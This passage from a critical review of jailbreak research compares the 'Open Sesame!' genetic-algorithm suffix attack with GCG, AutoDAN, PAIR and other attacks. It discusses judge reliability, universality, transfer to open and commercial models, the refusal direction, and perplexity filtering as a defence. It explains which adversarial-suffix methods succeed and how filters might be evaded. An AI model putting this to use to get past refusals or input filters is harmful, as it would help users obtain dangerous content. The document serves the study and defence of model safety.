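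GPT-4 isn't a perfect judge either. Liu and colleagues had five people judge, by majority vote, Llama-2's replies to 50 requests with GCG suffixes. The people and the keyword rule each counted seven replies as jailbreaks, but they gave the same verdict on only 38 of the 50. Since the totals are equal, the 12 disagreements must split evenly, which leaves only one reply that both counted as a jailbreak. The keyword rule therefore matched the people's success rate even though they rejected six of the seven replies it counted.

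Human judges labeled 7 of the 50 replies as jailbreaks (14%). GPT-4 labeled 12 and matched the human labels on 45 replies, so it must have included the same seven and added five more. GPT-3.5 labeled 37 (74%), possibly because Liu and colleagues recorded a success whenever the company's content filter stopped the judge from answering.

### Why Vicuna and Llama-2 change places

Llama-2 was slightly easier to jailbreak than Vicuna in Open Sesame's tests but much harder in tests by Liu and colleagues, where GCG scored 97.1% on Vicuna and 45.4% on Llama-2. Both teams used AdvBench and the 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 was also harder to jailbreak in other studies. Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes worked on 98% of held-out requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2, and PAIR succeeded far more often on a larger Vicuna model than on Llama-2.

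Leaving out the system prompt could not have given Open Sesame an advantage over the tests by Liu and colleagues, who ran Llama-2 without one. They mention that their genetic algorithm performs poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt, so they attacked the model in its weaker state. GCG still succeeded on fewer than half the requests.

The keyword rule doesn't explain the difference either. Llama-2 tends to lecture, so a keyword list containing "illegal" and "unethical" might count some compliant answers as refusals. If so, GCG's success rate should have risen when GPT-4 judged the answers instead, but it fell slightly, to 43.1%.

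Searching for one suffix that works across many requests may explain part of the discrepancy. On Llama-2, Zou and colleagues reported 56% success when they optimised a separate suffix for each request and 84% with a universal one. Open Sesame also searches across many requests, while Liu and colleagues ran GCG on one request at a time. This could explain a higher success rate on Llama-2, but not why Vicuna was harder to attack.

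The most likely explanation is the instruction and the scoring rule together. Even without a suffix, Llama-2 produced the target prefix far more often than Vicuna. If Llama-2 is just more likely to begin with a prescribed opening, a rule that checks for that opening will make it seem less safe than it is. Having people read full replies from both models would settle the question.

The harder model to jailbreak also changed between versions of "Open Sesame!". In the earlier preprint, Lapid and colleagues reported success rates of 92.3% to 96.7% on Vicuna and 80.7% to 98.0% on Llama-2, which made Llama-2 the harder target on average. That version counted any reply containing the target string as a success. The later version also excludes replies with refusal phrases. This extra condition can only lower a success rate, so it cannot have caused Llama-2's rise to between 95.5% and 99.7%. Something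 else in the experiment must have changed, and the journal article doesn't mention what.

### The refusal to compare with GCG

Lapid and colleagues say they do not compare their results with GCG's because attacking a black box is "far more arduous", but this is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. On held-out requests, GCG's universal suffixes scored 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. Open Sesame averaged about 95% on Vicuna and 98% on Llama-2, despite having much less information.

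Those figures probably measure different things. If they measured the same thing, a genetic algorithm that uses only text would have beaten a gradient-guided search on Llama-2, which would be the most remarkable finding in "Open Sesame!". AutoDAN's genetic algorithm uses the probability of the target prefix, which should make its search easier. Yet Liu and colleagues got only 27.3% on Llama-2 with a basic version that did not start from a handwritten jailbreak, and 60.8% with the full method. A genetic algorithm with less information seems unlikely to reach 98% by the same standard, though this evidence is indirect because AutoDAN's prompts, requests per search and scoring rule all differed from those in "Open Sesame!".

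The two attacks can be compared fairly even though they require different access to the model. Lapid and colleagues had access to both models and cite GCG's public code. They could have generated a GCG suffix, added the same instruction about how to begin the reply, and scored both attacks on the same held-out requests.

### How later papers treated Open Sesame

The AutoDAN and Takemoto papers don't make the comparison either. In the AutoDAN paper, Liu and colleagues cite "Open Sesame!" as concurrent work on token-level jailbreaks in black-box settings, and they credit both it and GCG with the idea of aiming for a reply that opens affirmatively. But they chose GCG and a handwritten jailbreak for their experiments. They describe GCG as openly available and a good example of attacks that optimise individual tokens.

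Limited availability may have put Open Sesame at a disadvantage. The journal article says its data are contained in the text and gives no link to code. Another team trying to reproduce the attack would also have had to guess the mutation rate and where to put the instruction, so a poor result could have come from a wrong guess.

Takemoto calls Open Sesame a black-box version of GCG. He says its prompts contain unreadable text and "are thought to be easily blocked", since a filter can look for improbable strings, but he did not test this on Open Sesame's suffixes. His own attack has the target model reword a harmful request in milder language until the request gets an answer. He compared this attack with PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks.

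That comparison is fairer than any between "Open Sesame!" and GCG, because each method had about 25 attempts per question and GPT-3.5 judged all the answers. On GPT-3.5, Takemoto's attack succeeded on 81.0% of questions, PAIR on 72.8% and the handwritten jailbreaks on 51.3%. On GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, his attack and PAIR each led once, and their scores were within a percentage point of each other. Open Sesame would have been hard to include in this test, because its score would depend entirely on whether its long search for a suffix counted towards the 25 attempts.

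## One suffix for many requests and many models

Researchers use "universal" both for a suffix that works on many requests to one model and for one that works on many models. Here, "universal" refers only to requests, and "transfer" means success on a model other than the one the attacker optimised on. Lapid and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak by requests, as one that needs no rewording "across a wide range of textual instances". Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use the word for transfer in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, so their title contradicts the claim in "Open Sesame!" less directly than it seems to.

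A jailbreak can work across models without working across requests, and vice versa. Liu and colleagues tested prompts that AutoDAN had written for single requests to Llama-2. The prompts worked 73% of the time when sent to Vicuna with their original requests, but only 28% of the time on other requests to Llama-2. Meade and colleagues found the reverse with GCG. Suffixes optimised on models trained the way Vicuna was mostly worked on new requests to the same model, but suffixes optimised on Vicuna had no effect on Llama-2.

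### Tests on new requests

Papers test whether a suffix or prompt is universal by attaching it to requests that the attack did not use to find it. The papers differ in how many requests the attack used in its search.

| Attack | Requests used in the search | Requests used in the test | Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Sesame | 70% of AdvBench | the other 30% | 95% | 98% |
| GCG, universal version | 25 | 100 others | 98% | 84% |
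| AutoDAN | 1 | the next 20 in AdvBench | 81% | 28% |
| GCG, single-request version | 1 | the next 20 in AdvBench | 31% | 13% |

The two GCG rows suggest that a suffix becomes universal because the attacker optimises it on many requests. When optimised on 25 requests, GCG did almost as well on new requests as on those 25 (98% against 100% on Vicuna, and 84% against 88% on Llama-2). When optimised on a single request, its success rate fell by about two thirds on both models, and on Vicuna it did slightly worse than a handwritten jailbreak (34%).

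In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2024) found instead that GCG suffixes are "inherently" universal and transferable, even when optimised on one request and one model. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' figures of 31% and 13%, unless the two teams were describing different suffixes. Liu and colleagues averaged over all their suffixes, whereas Huang and colleagues illustrated their finding with the best one.

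Other experiments support this explanation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) generated 100 GCG suffixes, each for one AdvBench request, and found one that worked well across a wide range of requests to a small Qwen model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests to Llama-3.2-1B and tried every suffix on all 20. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations (1.4%) succeeded. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

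Most suffixes optimized for a single request rarely work on others, but a few work on many, and an attacker needs only one of those. Open Sesame searches for one from the start by scoring every candidate on 50 requests.

### Repetition in AdvBench

A held-out test shows only that a suffix works on requests like those in the training set, and many AdvBench requests resemble one another. Meade and colleagues count 25 that contain the word "bomb". A random 70/30 split puts about 17 of those in the training set and 8 in the test set, so a suffix that worked on the first group would then be tested on similar requests. The some two dozen requests that Lapid and colleagues print also overlap, with two about insider trading, two about websites that sell illegal drugs and three about spreading fake news.

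Chao's and Mehrotra's teams had already raised this concern, and Mehrotra's team had selected a more varied set of 50 requests. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 of these and tested them on the other 25 and on four further datasets, which covered hate speech, controversial topics such as vaccination, ten kinds of malicious intent, and questions from an older collection of conversations. They used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge the replies, and measured how far the rate of harmful ones rose above the rate without a suffix. Subtracting this baseline matters because Vicuna answered 35% of the malicious-intent requests harmfully with no attack.

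On four models that developers had aligned by fine-tuning alone, the suffixes did slightly better on unseen AdvBench requests than on those used in the search. They did almost as well on three of the four other datasets and clearly worse on the fourth. Meade and colleagues warn that the suffixes might work less well on longer requests, since all the requests tested were of similar length.

Some evidence also suggests that repetition matters less than one would expect. Ball and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each suffix's original request was to the request they tried it on. Similarity helped, but it explained less than 5% of the variation in success on each of four models. If that also holds for evolved suffixes, near-duplicates in the test set would have inflated Open Sesame's score only a little. They would still make the test less informative, because a researcher learns little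 more from seven versions of a request than from one.

Universality across requests is therefore the best-supported part of the claim in "Open Sesame!", at least for Vicuna, where other researchers obtained it with GCG on more varied requests and with a stricter judge. The outside evidence for Llama-2 is much weaker. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama-2-7B, the results were low on average and varied widely from run to run, whereas Lapid and colleagues report no such variation.

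### Transfer within the Llama family

Lapid and colleagues tested transfer by applying the suffixes they had evolved on the two 7-billion-parameter models, unchanged, to the 13-billion-parameter versions. In the journal article, the second half of the results table is missing the heading that identifies which model the suffixes came from. The workshop version identifies them as Llama-2 suffixes. The last two columns below are averages over nine settings each.

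| Evolved on | Tested on | Lowest to highest | 20-token suffixes | 60-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b | 72.1–86.2% | 80.3% | 77.0% |
| Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-13b | 87.1–97.8% | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-13b | 72.1–86.8% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | 85.9–97.1% | 94.8% | 88.5% |

Lapid and colleagues attribute these results to "robust compatibility within the LLaMA model family". But Vicuna's suffixes worked better on the larger Llama-2 than on the larger Vicuna, which is the closer relative. Short suffixes also transferred better than long ones in all four pairings. That is odd if the suffixes contained something that both models responded to, since the long ones had three times as many tokens. The instruction about how to begin may again explain much of the success, but Lapid and colleagues give no success rate for the 13-billion-parameter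 models without a suffix.

Other teams found far less transfer between the same models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7b worked on 2.7% of requests to Llama-2-7b, and suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on 13.7% of requests to Vicuna. AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred from Llama-2 to Vicuna 73% of the time, but from Vicuna to Llama-2 only 6% of the time. Liu and colleagues optimised each suffix and prompt for a single request, so their test was harder than Lapid and colleagues' test.

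Meade and colleagues removed that difference by optimising each suffix on 25 requests. Their suffixes still did not transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. Even when they ran GCG on the 13-billion-parameter model itself, with up to 24 hours for each suffix, the rate of harmful replies rose by only 4 percentage points on average. It would be surprising if strings evolved on Vicuna, without gradients or access to the larger model, really jailbroke that model more than 90% of the time. The looser scoring rule in "Open Sesame!" probably explains much of the gap.

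Even if the transfer results are accurate, they cover only one model family, since all four models are based on LLaMA and use the same token vocabulary.

### Transfer to commercial models

GCG's developers ran a harder test. They optimised suffixes on two Vicuna models at once, and in one run on two Guanaco models as well, then tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. The attack jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of requests, GPT-4 on 46.9% and Claude 2 on 2.1%.

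These well-known figures are success rates for an ensemble of four suffixes: three short ones and a long one made by joining them. A request counted as jailbroken if any of the four worked. The best short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5, while a different suffix had the best result on GPT-4, at 34.5%. Joining the suffixes raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, whose responses were often requests for clarification. An attacker can try all four suffixes with little extra effort, but no single suffix was universal and also transferred well to every model.

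In the four-model run, transfer improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, even though the suffix kept getting slightly better on the models used to build it. The developers saw this as a sign of overfitting, in which the search adapts the suffix to peculiarities of those models. Liu and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps, which may be one reason they found so little transfer.

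Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put more weight on their tests of 13 open models, because a company can patch a chatbot or filter its inputs without telling anyone. Using the same combinations of source models as GCG's developers, they found some transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on average none to Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. They conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, but they don't rule out that such suffixes exist. They recommend that researchers state how many runs an attack took and test it on many models.

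Huang and colleagues later reported much higher rates. They changed the objective so that the search also suppresses the model's tendency to refuse, and optimised on Llama-3. Their universal attack transferred to GPT-4o on 76% of test requests and to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 48%. Both models are now well out of date. In *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues still described transfer between models as "limited" and proposed improving it by removing superfluous constraints from gradient-based attacks.

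### Why suffixes fail to transfer

Meade and colleagues think the target's training matters most. The models that resisted had been through preference optimisation, such as RLHF, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. The models that failed had only been trained to imitate good replies. To test this explanation, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama-2 on replies from the Llama-2 chat model. The copy refused almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five datasets. Yet GCG broke it within the first few optimisation steps, while the original resisted for much longer. A model can evidently learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without learning to resist a suffix.

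Ball and colleagues looked inside the models instead. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had shown that refusal depends largely on one direction among them, which a researcher can find by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

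Adding $v$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues then defined a suffix's push as the amount by which it moves a request away from refusal,

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and compared the push with the outcome in 990,000 pairings of a suffix with a request it was not made for.

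Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on every model. With the other measured factors held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 37 on Llama-2-7B and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna-13B, the request mattered even more than the push, and requests that the model already associated strongly with refusal were much harder to jailbreak. When Ball and colleagues rewarded a strong push during the search on Llama-3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 in 40,000 attempts. This supports a causal link, but 98% of the attempts still failed, so the push leaves much unexplained.

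This account also helps explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other. Suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's did on Llama-3.2. AutoDAN's prompts and Liu's GCG suffixes also transferred better from Llama-2 to Vicuna than from Vicuna to Llama-2. Open Sesame is the exception, because its suffixes transferred best to Llama-2. Nobody has measured whether its evolved suffixes push a model away from refusal.

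### The referee's doubt

The journal referee who found the idea of a universal jailbreak too ambitious was apparently thinking of transfer, where a single exploit works on differently trained models. Lapid and colleagues were also asked how to apply the algorithm to a new model, and answered that "any LLM (Fig. 1) will easily do".

That answer addresses only the search method. Anyone can run the genetic algorithm on another model, but each run produces a new string. Being able to run the search doesn't show that it would succeed on that model, and has no bearing on whether the old string would work there. The referee reasonably doubted that a single exploit would work on all models, and later work on transfer has mostly supported that doubt.

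### Perplexity filtering

A suffix that works on a model may still fail against a product built on that model, because the company can check inputs before the model sees them. One simple check uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

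A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Ordinary sentences have much lower perplexity than strings of random tokens. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with the small model GPT-2 and found an average of 23 for a handwritten jailbreak, 1,532 for GCG's prompts on Vicuna and 1,028 for those on Llama-2.

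They then set a threshold based on AdvBench's own requests and rejected any input above it. GCG's success rate fell from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna and from 45.4% to zero on Llama-2, while the success rate of AutoDAN's readable prompts did not fall. It is a little surprising that two fifths of GCG's successes on Vicuna survived, given the higher average there. A few extremely improbable strings can greatly raise an average, so many of the others may have scored low enough to pass. A company would have to set its threshold more carefully, since customers paste in code, tables and misspelt text that look nothing like AdvBench's tidy English sentences.

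Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity or a second language model might detect their "garbage" tokens, and they list the visibility of the suffix as a limitation, but they did not measure how detectable it is. Their suffixes would probably evade detection no better than GCG's, since the search never rewards likely sequences of tokens. Computing the perplexity of the finished strings with GPT-2 would have shown whether this is true and taken very little compute.
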